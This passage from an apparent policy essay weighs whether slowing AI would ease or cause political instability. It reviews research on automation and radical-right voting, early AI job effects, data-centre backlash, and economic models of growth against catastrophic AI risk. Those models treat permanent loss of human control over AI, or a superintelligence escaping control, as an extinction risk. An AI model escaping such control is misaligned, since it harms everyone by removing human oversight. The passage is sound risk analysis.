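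Olson thought growth could cause trouble even among people who gained from it, because it weakens the ties of family, class and guild that hold a society together and gives some people wealth without the status or political power they think should go with it. It also brings people into cities, where agitators can reach them easily. He pointed to Russia's rapid growth before the 1917 revolution and Cuba's progress before Castro. He also cited the growing Communist vote in Czechoslovakia in the 1950s, but that was a bad example because the Communists controlled those elections.

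Olson wrote that even if unrest had followed every boom in history, something else happening at the same time might have caused it. He also believed that rapid decline destabilises a country as much as rapid growth does, so his theory implies that a recession caused by AI policy could be destabilising too. He recommended slow, steady improvement.

Alexis de Tocqueville had made a similar claim about France in *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856). He observed that France had grown richer in the decades before 1789, and that the regions where life had improved most became the main centres of the revolution. He thought people put up with hardship while it seems unavoidable and find it intolerable once they can imagine escaping it. But a terrible harvest in 1788 also made bread very expensive, and in 1962 the sociologist James Davies proposed that revolutions are most likely when a long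 improvement ends in a sudden reversal. If Davies is right, slowing AI after several years of fast growth would be more dangerous than slowing it before the growth begins.

The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968) that education, cities and mass media raise people's hopes faster than the economy can satisfy them. In his account, frustrated people who cannot get ahead in private life turn to politics, and the country becomes unstable if its parties, courts and civil service are too weak to handle their demands. Rich democracies have much stronger institutions than the countries he had in mind, but those institutions are slow. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, worries that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from "an amusing toy" to something as capable as a country of geniuses.

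Later data mostly contradict the general claim that growth destabilises governments. Coups are more likely after slow growth, and far-right parties tend to gain when growth falls. West Germany and Japan grew very fast after 1945 and remained stable, which The American Interest attributes to clear rules that the Allies had largely imposed. But this evidence covers growth of all kinds, and Olson's argument is stronger for growth that comes from replacing workers.

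In the Swing riots of 1830, English farm workers smashed threshing machines that took away their winter work. Farmers had bought more of the machines in parishes whose heavy soil suited wheat, and Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth used this as a natural experiment in *Rage against the Machines* (2020). They found that the machines were an important cause of the riots. There was less rioting where workers could find other jobs, and more where the enclosure of common land had already made them poor.

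### Robots and radical-right votes

Workers who lose out to machines today usually protest by voting. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) measures how this affects elections in Western Europe. A voter's current job is a poor guide to their exposure to automation, since robots may be the reason a former factory worker now drives a taxi. The paper therefore estimates exposure from the jobs each person would probably have held before automation, how easily machines can do those jobs, and how quickly the person's country was installing robots.

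More exposed people were more likely to support the radical right, even after Anelli and colleagues controlled for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, traditional values and globalisation. In France in 2002, where exposure was especially unequal, the gap in support between more and less exposed voters was as much as 6.5 percentage points. Exposed people were also less likely to have a permanent contract and less satisfied with their government and with democracy.

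The same researchers found a similar pattern in election results from 14 Western European countries between 1993 and 2016. They predicted each country's robot adoption from how quickly other countries adopted robots. This makes it less likely that something local, such as a badly run regional government, caused both the robot adoption and the voting pattern.

*Political Machinery* (2018), by Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen, compared local labour markets in the United States and found that Donald Trump did better in the 2016 election where industry had adopted more robots. It calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency, if exposure to robots had not increased in the years just before the election. Trump won each of those states by less than a percentage point, so a small effect was enough to change the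 result, as it was with Chinese imports.

Stanig told PsyPost that he suspects the protest took a right-wing form partly because labour unions had declined. If so, automation makes people want change, and which change they vote for depends on the parties and organisations available.

*The “Losers of Automation”* finds that the risk of automation increases radical-right voting among people who say they are coping on their present income, so poverty is apparently not what matters most. These voters still have something to lose, and radical-right parties offer to protect it. This weakens the case that economic growth would calm people, because fear of losing a job can spread while incomes are still rising.

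*How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* studies AI itself, measuring each occupation's exposure by comparing patents with the tasks its workers do. Across 26 European countries, workers in more exposed occupations were more likely to support the radical right. The surveys date from 2016 to 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, so the result is better evidence of which workers already leaned this way than of how they react to today's AI. Robots mostly replaced factory workers, whereas AI can also replace office workers with degrees, who may protest in other ways.

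### Early effects on jobs and pay

The clearest sign that AI is hurting some workers comes from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) followed workers through September 2025 using data from ADP, the country's largest payroll software provider. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 16 percent relative to less exposed work, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. More experienced workers kept their jobs, and pay changed little. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace work rather than assist with it.

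The same pattern appears in France in a milder form. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that since late 2022, firms have cut permanent hiring of young people more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. But fewer employees are also leaving their jobs, and firms that use AI intensively employ about as many people in total as other firms.

Unemployment figures show no sign of a crisis. Young graduates should be among the first to suffer, but *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in their unemployment in June, July and August of this year compared with earlier summers. Nor did it rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without a degree. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly 2 percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate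 did not rise significantly this summer either. A Yale Budget Lab analysis in October also found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026).

These results do not necessarily conflict with the payroll study. A graduate who cannot find work as a programmer may become a teacher or a sales manager. Exposed occupations then lose young workers, but unemployment stays the same. That graduate may still earn less than they had hoped.

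The evidence on pay is weaker. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study by the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations using records of how people use Claude. They estimate that heavy AI use reduced real wage growth by 6.7 percent after 2023 and had no detectable effect on employment. The reduction was 10.7 percent for the lowest-paid quarter and not significant for top earners. They put the total loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or roughly $4,800 each. They conclude that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the opposite, with fewer jobs for the young and little change in pay. Low wages had also risen unusually fast during the labour shortages of 2021 and 2022, so some of the later slowdown may be unrelated to AI.

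*AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9 percent said they had been promoted or had advanced because of it. A survey like this misses the harm from jobs that employers decided not to advertise, since people rarely know about them.

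So far, AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start a career, though without raising unemployment. That could still matter politically, because Cotofan and colleagues found that people who go through hard economic times between 18 and 25 are more hostile to outsiders for life. The workers losing out in the payroll data are nearly the same age. But the finding concerns general economic hardship, and a weak market for junior programmers is much less severe.

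### What voters think of AI

Many more people dislike the speed of AI development than have lost anything to it. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans, thought AI was developing too quickly, and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In the same poll, about eight in ten wanted the government to make protecting workers a high priority (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Most also considered economic growth highly important, so many people evidently want both growth and slower AI development.

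The clearest protest so far has been against data centres. On 3 November, voters in ten states sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77 percent of votes went against development. According to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026), voters in Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, also removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported the project. Democrats who had campaigned against the data centre boom won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans.

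It is harder to know how many votes the issue moved. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) points out that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost their seats had records favourable to AI. But Republicans in Congress tend to support data centres, so many of the winners probably had similar records, and the party did badly generally. CBS News exit polls found that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters but not the most important issue. Most Republican voters opposed having a data centre nearby, but they mostly voted Republican anyway (*Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, CBS News, 2026).

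Andy Masley, a researcher who reviewed the polling, thinks public anger at data centres is mostly about electricity bills and noise, according to TechSpot's *Data center backlash isn't about AI, it's about who pays the bills* (2026). Amodei sees it as largely an outlet for wider economic worries about AI. If Masley is right, companies could win back much of the public by paying for the extra electricity, as Anthropic has already promised to do, but if Amodei is right, people would direct their anger at something else.

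A randomised survey supports parts of both views. *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) describes how University of Virginia researchers asked 809 adults how they would feel about a new data centre, warehouse, nuclear power plant or landfill within ten miles of their home. Each person judged only one type of facility. Data centres were less popular than nuclear plants. People expected data centres to benefit the country most, the state less and the town least. They also thought data centre developers were the most likely to break promises. Residents expect the gains to go to someone else, which is the problem of broad-based growth on a local scale.

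Nearly all of this is dislike rather than political instability. Voters used lawful elections to block projects and replace officials they opposed, and an established party benefited most. Similar votes have stopped airports and power stations without endangering democracy. The polls on the pace of AI are even weaker evidence, because respondents give up nothing by saying that AI is moving too fast.

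A few findings come closer to showing political strain. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well, and distrust of all established parties can help an extreme one. Some campaigners describe data centres in zero-sum terms. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes a Texas organiser who said rural voters understood that "the same people who are closing our schools" were "giving billions to data centers". The complaint has some basis, because Texas exempts data centres from sales tax and schools could have used the money. Still, an investment boom produced the attitude that growth is supposed to prevent. The robot studies remain the best evidence of strain, because they link automation to votes for radical parties.

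### Paying the losers

Growth also makes it easier to compensate people who lose from it. In the example of five households, the richest gains $19,000 and three others lose $4,000 between them. A 21 percent tax on the richest household's gain would fully repay the losers, and the country would still be 5 percent richer. But repaying them would only return them to where they started. For all five households to be 5 percent better off, the tax would have to take $12,750, about two-thirds of the gain.

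Growth from AI could fund a lot of compensation. In the substantial scenario that Korinek and colleagues describe, American GDP in 2030 is 8.3 percent higher than it would be without AI. In today's economy, that would be about $2.8 trillion a year. American governments collect about a quarter of GDP in taxes, and the same share of the extra output would be about $700 billion, or roughly $2,600 for every adult. The figure could be lower, because the United States taxes investment income more lightly than wages, and AI may shift income from workers to investors. Delaying AI would postpone this revenue.

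Italo Colantone, who worked on the robot studies, is fairly optimistic because firms that adopt robots are successful, so in principle they produce the money to help people who lose out. Bocconi University quotes him contrasting automation with competition from imports, which destroyed whole industrial districts. But his own research found a political backlash to automation even in a part of the world with some of the most generous welfare states.

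Amodei has proposed several ways to share the gains. For the near term he suggests wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when people have to take a lower-paid job. If a policy covered half the gap, someone who went from $60,000 to $45,000 would receive $7,500 a year. He also suggests tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, training grants, and better services for matching workers to jobs. If AI permanently reduces the demand for human labour, he thinks a large share of workers will need long-term income support, such as a universal basic income, funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. Another option is to give everyone an investment account, so that they own part of what replaces their labour.

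Amodei doesn't assume that any of this will happen by itself. He fears an economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting", and he admits that policy cannot directly give people the sense of purpose they get from work. His focus on American policy also leaves out countries that buy their AI from abroad. A government can most easily tax profits that companies earn at home, so these countries could lose jobs without gaining much of a tax base.

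Cheaper services are another possible benefit. If AI halves the price of legal advice, tutoring and accounting, a household that spends $4,000 a year on them saves $2,000, enough to offset a $2,000 pay cut. But most families spend far more on housing than on these services, and AI cannot lower housing prices by creating more land.

Historically, technology has generally raised wages in the end, but this can take a long time. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker in Britain grew by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages grew by 12 percent. Wages then caught up, and later generations became much richer than the hand-loom weavers, many of whom had died by then. Britain had machine-breaking and frequent unrest during those sixty years but no revolution, so a stable country can survive a long period in which growth is not broad-based.

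### Whether slowing AI would ease the disruption

If fast automation causes political trouble, slowing AI could reduce it, but only some kinds of slowdown would. Suppose AI eventually forces 10 million Americans to change occupation. If this happens over five years, 2 million have to switch each year. If it takes ten years, 1 million do, and more of the change can happen through retirement and new workers choosing other careers. If AI is delayed by five months but the change still takes five years, 2 million people a year still have to switch. That delay helps only if governments use it to prepare, for example by setting up wage insurance. If capabilities jumped when a pause ended, the change could be even faster.

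Slower deployment would do the most to protect jobs in the near term, whereas a training pause would only delay the disruption from better models. Pacing that lasted for years could spread out the disruption, but the versions under discussion would mostly delay it by months.

The political benefit of faster growth could be about as large as the political cost of automation. For a far-right party with 10 percent of the vote, Brueckner and Gruener's estimates imply that raising growth from 2 percent to 4.5 percent would reduce its share by 0.4 to 2.2 percentage points. If AI exposed another quarter of voters to automation, and each became 3 to 6.5 points more likely to support the party, its share would rise by about 0.8 to 1.6 points. These assumptions lean high because 6.5 points was an extreme case, and nobody knows whether office workers will react to AI as factory workers did to robots.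 The growth estimates already include the ordinary disruption that comes with growth, so only disruption beyond that should count against AI.

A slowdown might also cause less resentment than its opponents expect, because Americans who think AI is moving too fast outnumber those who think it is moving too slowly by eight to one. That could change if a slowdown cost people jobs or if other countries visibly pulled ahead. Faster growth might prevent some extremism, but faster automation might also cause some, and both effects should be counted. On present evidence, slowing AI could make politics calmer overall.

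## Models that weigh growth against catastrophic risk

Slower AI development would cost people income, but it might save their lives. Economists and philosophers have built several models that compare these effects. Most measure catastrophic risk, the chance that advanced AI causes deaths on a global scale, as the chance of human extinction.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

The best-known economic model is in Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024. Jones sets aside the weak links that dominate his later work and assumes that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year. Each year of using it also carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Society can stop at any time and keep the income it has reached. Jones made up the 1 percent figure to show how the trade-off works.

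Whether to keep using AI depends on how much people value staying alive compared with consumption, meaning what they spend on goods and services. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption. Another year of AI then brings a gain worth 10 percent of consumption and a 1 percent chance of losing something worth six times consumption. The expected loss is 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the gain, so it makes sense to continue. As people get richer, they value their lives more relative to consumption, and they should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. If the risk is 2 percent a year, the expected loss starts at 12 percent and nobody should use the AI at all.

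How soon people reach the stopping point depends on diminishing returns to consumption. A second car improves someone's life less than the first did. Economists use a number, γ (gamma), to describe how quickly the returns diminish. The table shows the wellbeing that Jones's model assigns to different levels of consumption, on a scale where death is 0 and the average American today is at 6.

| Consumption compared with today | Wellbeing if γ = 1 | Wellbeing if γ = 2 |
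|---|---|---|
| The same | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Twice as much | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| 4 times as much | 7.4 | 6.75 |
| 55 times as much | 10.0 | 6.98 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 7.0 |

When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption helps equally. Society should then use the AI for 40 years, until people consume 55 times as much as today, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, wellbeing can never exceed 7 however rich people get. Society should then stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total extinction risk of 4 percent. Jones prefers values above 1, as do many economists, partly because a γ of 1 or less would justify almost any gamble for unlimited wealth.

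### Longer lives

In Jones's second model, AI poses a one-time risk of extinction instead of a yearly one. Society chooses once between adopting AI now, which carries that risk, and never adopting it, in which case growth continues at 2 percent. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| | Growth of 10% | Growth of 10% and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption at once | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
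|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ close to 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 2, even unlimited wealth is worth a risk of only 7.1 percent, because it would raise wellbeing from 6 to 7, and ordinary growth would eventually bring people much of that gain. In the same formula, growth of 12 percent is worth a risk of 5.2 percent, and growth of 4.5 percent is worth 2.9 percent.

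Longer lives raise the tolerable risk much more than faster growth does. Jones supposes that AI might cut the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. When γ is 2, this raises the tolerable risk from 4.9 percent to 29 percent, because extra money matters less as people get richer, while a death prevented by medicine is worth as much as a death prevented by avoiding a catastrophe. Much of the case for taking large risks therefore depends on AI's medical benefits. If specialised medical AI could provide these without superintelligence, people would have much less reason to accept the risk.

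Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the tolerable risk of extinction. If AI brings only wealth, the tolerable risk falls towards zero, because extinction would destroy a long future that was going to be rich anyway. If AI also lengthens lives, the tolerable risk can exceed 90 percent in Jones's example, because every later generation would live longer. That result depends on adding up years of life across everyone who will ever live.

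Jones compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, but most proposals would only delay it. His formula can be adapted to a two-year delay. Suppose γ is 2, the extinction risk today is 5 percent, and AI would raise growth to 12 percent. The delay would reduce later output by about 18 percent, yet it would be worthwhile if two years of safety work cut the risk from 5 percent to below 4.8 percent. If AI would also halve the death rate, the risk would have to fall to about 3.9 percent. A fairly small gain in safety can therefore justify a short delay, although Jones's model includes no way for safety to improve over time.

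A 2024 post by Tom Houlden, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extends the model to pauses. Houlden later found an error in the code, and in the corrected version some pause is best in cases where the original result was no pause.

### What safety is worth in money

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI is coming and asks how much to spend on making it safer. American regulators value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person of about $85,000. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

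In Jones's main case, the extinction risk over the next ten years is 1 percent. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones concludes that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. He also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP but was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

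These percentages look too high for the assumptions behind them. Jones values removing the entire removable risk at about 60 percent of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8 percent a year for ten years costs 158 percent of one year's GDP. He seems to count the cost of one year of spending but the benefits of ten. If he counted the cost of all ten years, the best level of spending would be zero at a 1 percent risk, about 8 percent of GDP a year at a 5 percent risk, and 15.8 percent only at a 10 percent risk.

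The correction matters less to people who think the risk is high. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Anyone who accepts those estimates, and his assumptions about how much spending can reduce the risk, should still support very large safety spending. Jones counts only people alive today in his main case, and including future generations would justify spending more.

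### The best time to launch superintelligence

The basic model in Bostrom's paper on timing counts years of life and leaves out income. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine could keep everyone's chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's is now, which would give people an average of 1,400 more years. If the only options were to launch now or never, launching would increase life expectancy as long as the chance of extinction was below 97 percent, because even a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years.

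A third option is to wait, because safety research might make a later launch less dangerous. Let m<sub>0</sub> be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m<sub>1</sub> the yearly death rate after a successful launch, p<sub>0</sub> the extinction risk of launching today, and r the rate at which safety research reduces that risk. The extinction risk of launching after t years is then p<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−rt</sup>.

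To find the best delay, consider someone who could launch now, when the risk is P, or wait slightly longer. Waiting makes the launch safer, which is a gain at the rate rP. It also adds a little ordinary life, which is a gain of m<sub>1</sub> because one ordinary year is 1/1,400 of the life expected after a successful launch. But the person may die while waiting, at the rate m<sub>0</sub>, and lose a long life that they would have had with probability 1 − P, which is a loss of m<sub>0</sub>(1 − P).

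Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gains exceed the loss. They are equal when the risk has fallen to (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)/(m<sub>0</sub> + r), and the time this takes is

t* = (1/r) ln[p<sub>0</sub>(m<sub>0</sub> + r)/(m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the risk is already low enough and the best delay is zero.

Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a fifth each year, so r is 0.223. With m<sub>0</sub> at 1/40 and m<sub>1</sub> at 1/1,400, the best time to launch is after about 3.2 years, when the risk has fallen to 9.8 percent. Life expectancy is then about 1,169 years, compared with 1,120 for an immediate launch. Waiting ten years would reduce the risk to 2.1 percent but lower life expectancy to about 1,076 years, because more than a fifth of the people alive today would have died before the launch.

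The next table gives the best delay for other starting points.

| Extinction risk today | Risk falls 5% a year | Risk falls 20% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 0.6 years |
| 20% | none | 3.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 8.8 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 18 years | 9.4 years | 4.6 years |

At a starting risk of 20 percent, waiting is pointless if safety progress is slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. The longest delays occur when the starting risk is high and safety progress is fairly slow.

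In Bostrom's basic model, the best delay is longer if people care less about the distant future and shorter if they expect life to be much better after superintelligence. The old and the sick have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and healthy do. In a more detailed version, Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after superintelligence becomes technically possible, because researchers can finally study the real system. The best plan is then often to develop superintelligence quickly, but pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely.

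### The case for counting future people

Bostrom states clearly that the formula counts only people alive today, and this is critics' main objection. The formula gives no weight to the later generations that extinction would prevent from existing. Many living people also care whether those generations exist. They want their grandchildren to have children, and they would consider the end of humanity worse than their own death. Bostrom discusses how concern for relatives could affect the best timing, but he thinks the effects might roughly cancel out, because the young also want their parents and grandparents to live.

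The formula also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of one person in ten, even though humanity would survive in the second case. Jones acknowledges that his models have the same problem and that treating extinction as worse would lower the risk people should accept.

Even limited concern for the future changes Bostrom's answer a lot. If people alive today would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity safer, they could wait about 11 years in the 3.2-year example, and the risk at launch would be about 1.7 percent instead of 9.8 percent.

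Critics also question the 1,400-year figure, because medicine might greatly extend lives without superintelligence, and the people in control of superintelligence might not share its benefits with everyone. Bostrom finds that a large medical advance would justify a longer wait, but he does not estimate how likely one is. Some critics add that a badly designed superintelligence, or a tyrant who controlled one, could make people's lives miserable for a very long time, which may be worse than death. Bostrom says that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

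Bostrom's earlier essay "Astronomical Waste" (2003) counts everyone who could ever live and reaches a very different conclusion. If humanity eventually settles other star systems, the future could contain vastly more people than the present, so every year of delay wastes enormous potential. But the future could also last billions of years. If it lasts one billion, cutting extinction risk by 1 percentage point saves an average of 10 million years, so a delay of up to about 10 million years would be worth accepting for that reduction.

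The gap between 3.2 years and 10 million years comes almost entirely from which people are counted. Someone could reject both figures, for example by giving future people some weight but less than people alive now. "Astronomical Waste" also assumes that delay reduces the risk and creates no dangers of its own, which is much harder to believe of a million-year delay than of a two-year one.

### When standing still is dangerous

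All of these comparisons treat a world without advanced AI as fairly safe from extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) challenge that assumption in *Existential Risk and Growth*. If some technology is already dangerous, stagnation leaves people exposed to it indefinitely. They argue that total risk is typically lowest at a positive growth rate, which may well be high, and that below this rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer.

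An earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), sets out the reasoning in detail. It starts with the hazard rate, here the yearly chance of a catastrophe. The total danger depends on how high that rate is at each level of technology and how long the world stays at that level.

Suppose existing technology, such as nuclear weapons, carries a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year. If technology stopped advancing forever, humanity would have a 37 percent chance of surviving the next thousand years and less than a 1 percent chance of surviving five thousand. Now suppose continued progress would raise the hazard rate to 0.5 percent for fifty years and then bring it close to zero, perhaps because of better vaccines and defences. Humanity's chance of surviving would be about 78 percent. If progress went twice as fast, the dangerous period would last only twenty-five years and the chance would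 rise to about 88 percent.

The hazard rate might fall in this way because rich people spend more on safety. As in Jones's model, extra consumption matters less to people as they get richer, while their lives become more valuable to them. A society might therefore accept dangerous technology while it is poor and pay to make it safe once it is richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the resulting rise and fall in danger an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a proposed pattern in which pollution rises and then falls as countries develop.

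This is a serious argument against permanent stagnation, but a much weaker one against a pause. At a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, a two-year pause adds about 0.2 percentage points of risk, which is worth accepting if the pause makes advanced AI even slightly safer.

The argument also depends on all technology speeding up or slowing down together, whereas a pause would slow AI but not vaccine research. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how much this matters with an example in which safety measures improve at a fixed pace while dangerous technology accelerates. The dangerous technology then arrives before the measures that would control it, and a catastrophe that humanity might have avoided becomes certain. Someone who thinks AI safety research needs time more than it needs better models should find this example more realistic.

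AI may also be most dangerous when someone first builds a much more capable system. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk. If the risk of each such step doesn't depend on how quickly it comes, going faster changes only when people face that risk. Stagnation would avoid the risk from the remaining steps, though people would still face whatever danger existing technology poses.

Finally, the argument holds only if the safety spending happens. In the model, a planner buys more protection as society gets richer, but AI companies and countries racing each other may not. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a sufficiently extreme policy failure could make faster growth more dangerous. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that a lack of coordination could prevent the fall in risk. They also note that the original argument applies to an economy in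 which humans are still in charge, which would no longer be true if they lost control of AI.

### Learning while waiting

A delay can be useful even if it makes nothing safer, because people may learn how dangerous the technology is. Suppose AI has a 90 percent chance of being safe and bringing benefits worth 100, including 5 in the first year, and a 10 percent chance of being unsafe and doing irreversible damage worth 200. Adopting it now is worth 70 on average. If a year of research would reveal whether it is safe, waiting is worth 85.5, because people would lose only the first year's benefits if AI is safe and would not adopt it otherwise.

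In "Regulating Transformative Technologies" (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman found that society should adopt a technology gradually while learning about its risks. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster growth becomes a reason to adopt it more slowly, contrary to the usual argument that AI's economic promise makes delay expensive.

Joshua Gans, also an economist, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2025 by assuming that people discover AI's harms only by using it. They would then learn nothing by waiting, and in the example, waiting a year would be worth 65.5, less than adopting now. People find problems sooner if they use AI sooner, and the case for early use is stronger if they can withdraw it when something goes wrong.

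Both results could be right, but about different dangers. People probably have to use chatbots widely to find out how they affect schools or elections, and mistakes there are at least partly reversible. Nobody can safely use trial and error to find out whether a superintelligence would escape human control. These results may therefore favor pausing training over slowing deployment, because people could keep learning from existing models without anyone taking the irreversible step of building a superintelligence. But they might learn little about the dangers of much more capable systems.

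### Pacing when nobody knows how well safety research works

In Bostrom's formula, r determines what a delay achieves, but nobody has measured it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks what a government can promise without knowing r. Gan models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed, with a 75 percent chance of permanently losing control of AI during that time. The 75 percent figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not from data.

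The government promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling of close to 1 percent and to delay no new level of capability by more than 12 months, in case a rival takes the lead. Without protection, the final AI model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Under the central estimate, devoting all the company's computing power to safety research would halve the danger every 2.9 months, so reaching the ceiling would take at least 17 months. The government has 30 months in total, so it can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as that estimate assumes.

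Gan separates two sources of danger. One comes from having a powerful model in use and grows with every month. The other comes from each step up in capability and doesn't depend on speed. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, so on its own it increases the total danger. In this model, extra time makes AI safer only if people use it for safety research.

The plan that Gan studies most closely therefore starts by devoting all computing power to safety. Development then follows its original path a year late. Because the supply of computing power quadruples in that year, development needs only an eighth instead of half, and the rest can go to safety research. If safety research is just productive enough for both promises to hold under this plan, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years.

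That 13 percent obscures a severe short-run loss, because customers get no AI services for the first two years. If the central estimate of safety research's productivity is right, a milder plan that starts with seven and a half months of safety research works, and the loss over five years is 4.1 percent. Gan reports the lost services and the remaining risk separately and does not put a price on the risk.

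A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), finds a way to reduce the risk without delaying AI. If companies divert computing power from customers to safety, and divert more of it early on, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 51 percent while new models arrive on their original dates. Customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. The remaining risk is still enormous, but the result shows that society can reduce risk by limiting what people can do with AI now, instead of giving up future income by slowing AI progress.

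### What each model counts

| Model | Cost of waiting or of safety | Benefit | Important omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones on using AI | Lost consumption and shorter lives | No extinction from AI | Safety research, rival countries |
| Jones on spending | Money spent on safety | Lower extinction risk | Delay, rival countries |
| Bostrom on timing | Deaths before the launch | A safer launch | Future people; economic growth |
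| Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" | A later start to settling space | More chance of a long future | Special concern for people alive now |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | More time exposed to existing dangers | Fewer or later risky steps | Slowing AI while other technology advances |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Lost productivity | Knowledge of harms before they become permanent | Rival countries |
| Gans | Lost productivity and lost experience | Fewer early harms | Rival countries |
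| Gan on pacing | Fewer AI services for customers | More safety research | A rival's decisions; recession |

None of these models has a term for extremism, unstable government or war caused by slow growth. Bostrom comes closest, since he lists conflict as a possible side effect of a pause and tests a version of his model in which the death rate doubles during the wait. But he has in mind dangers from nearly superintelligent AI that already exists by then, which might help people make bioweapons, disrupt politics or set off a major war. Those dangers would threaten a booming economy as much as a stagnant one.

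Trammell and Aschenbrenner's hazard rate could include nuclear war, but it depends on technology and safety policy, not on whether voters feel they are becoming better off. Including instability caused by stagnation would still not require a new kind of model, because a resulting war would raise the yearly death rate in Bostrom's formula, just as a disease would.

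## How much weight instability adds to the cost of a pause

The sixth premise is that the harm from instability is large compared with the safety that slowing down would provide. Because war and unrest kill people, we can test this roughly by adding those deaths to a model that already compares deaths from waiting with deaths from AI.

### Three costs of a pause

Arguments against a pause often run three costs together: lost income, deaths that earlier medical advances would have prevented, and instability.

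The first two costs would exist even if slow growth never made anyone more hostile. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, about 62 million a year, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths. Anyone who opposes a pause because of those deaths does not need the stagnation argument.

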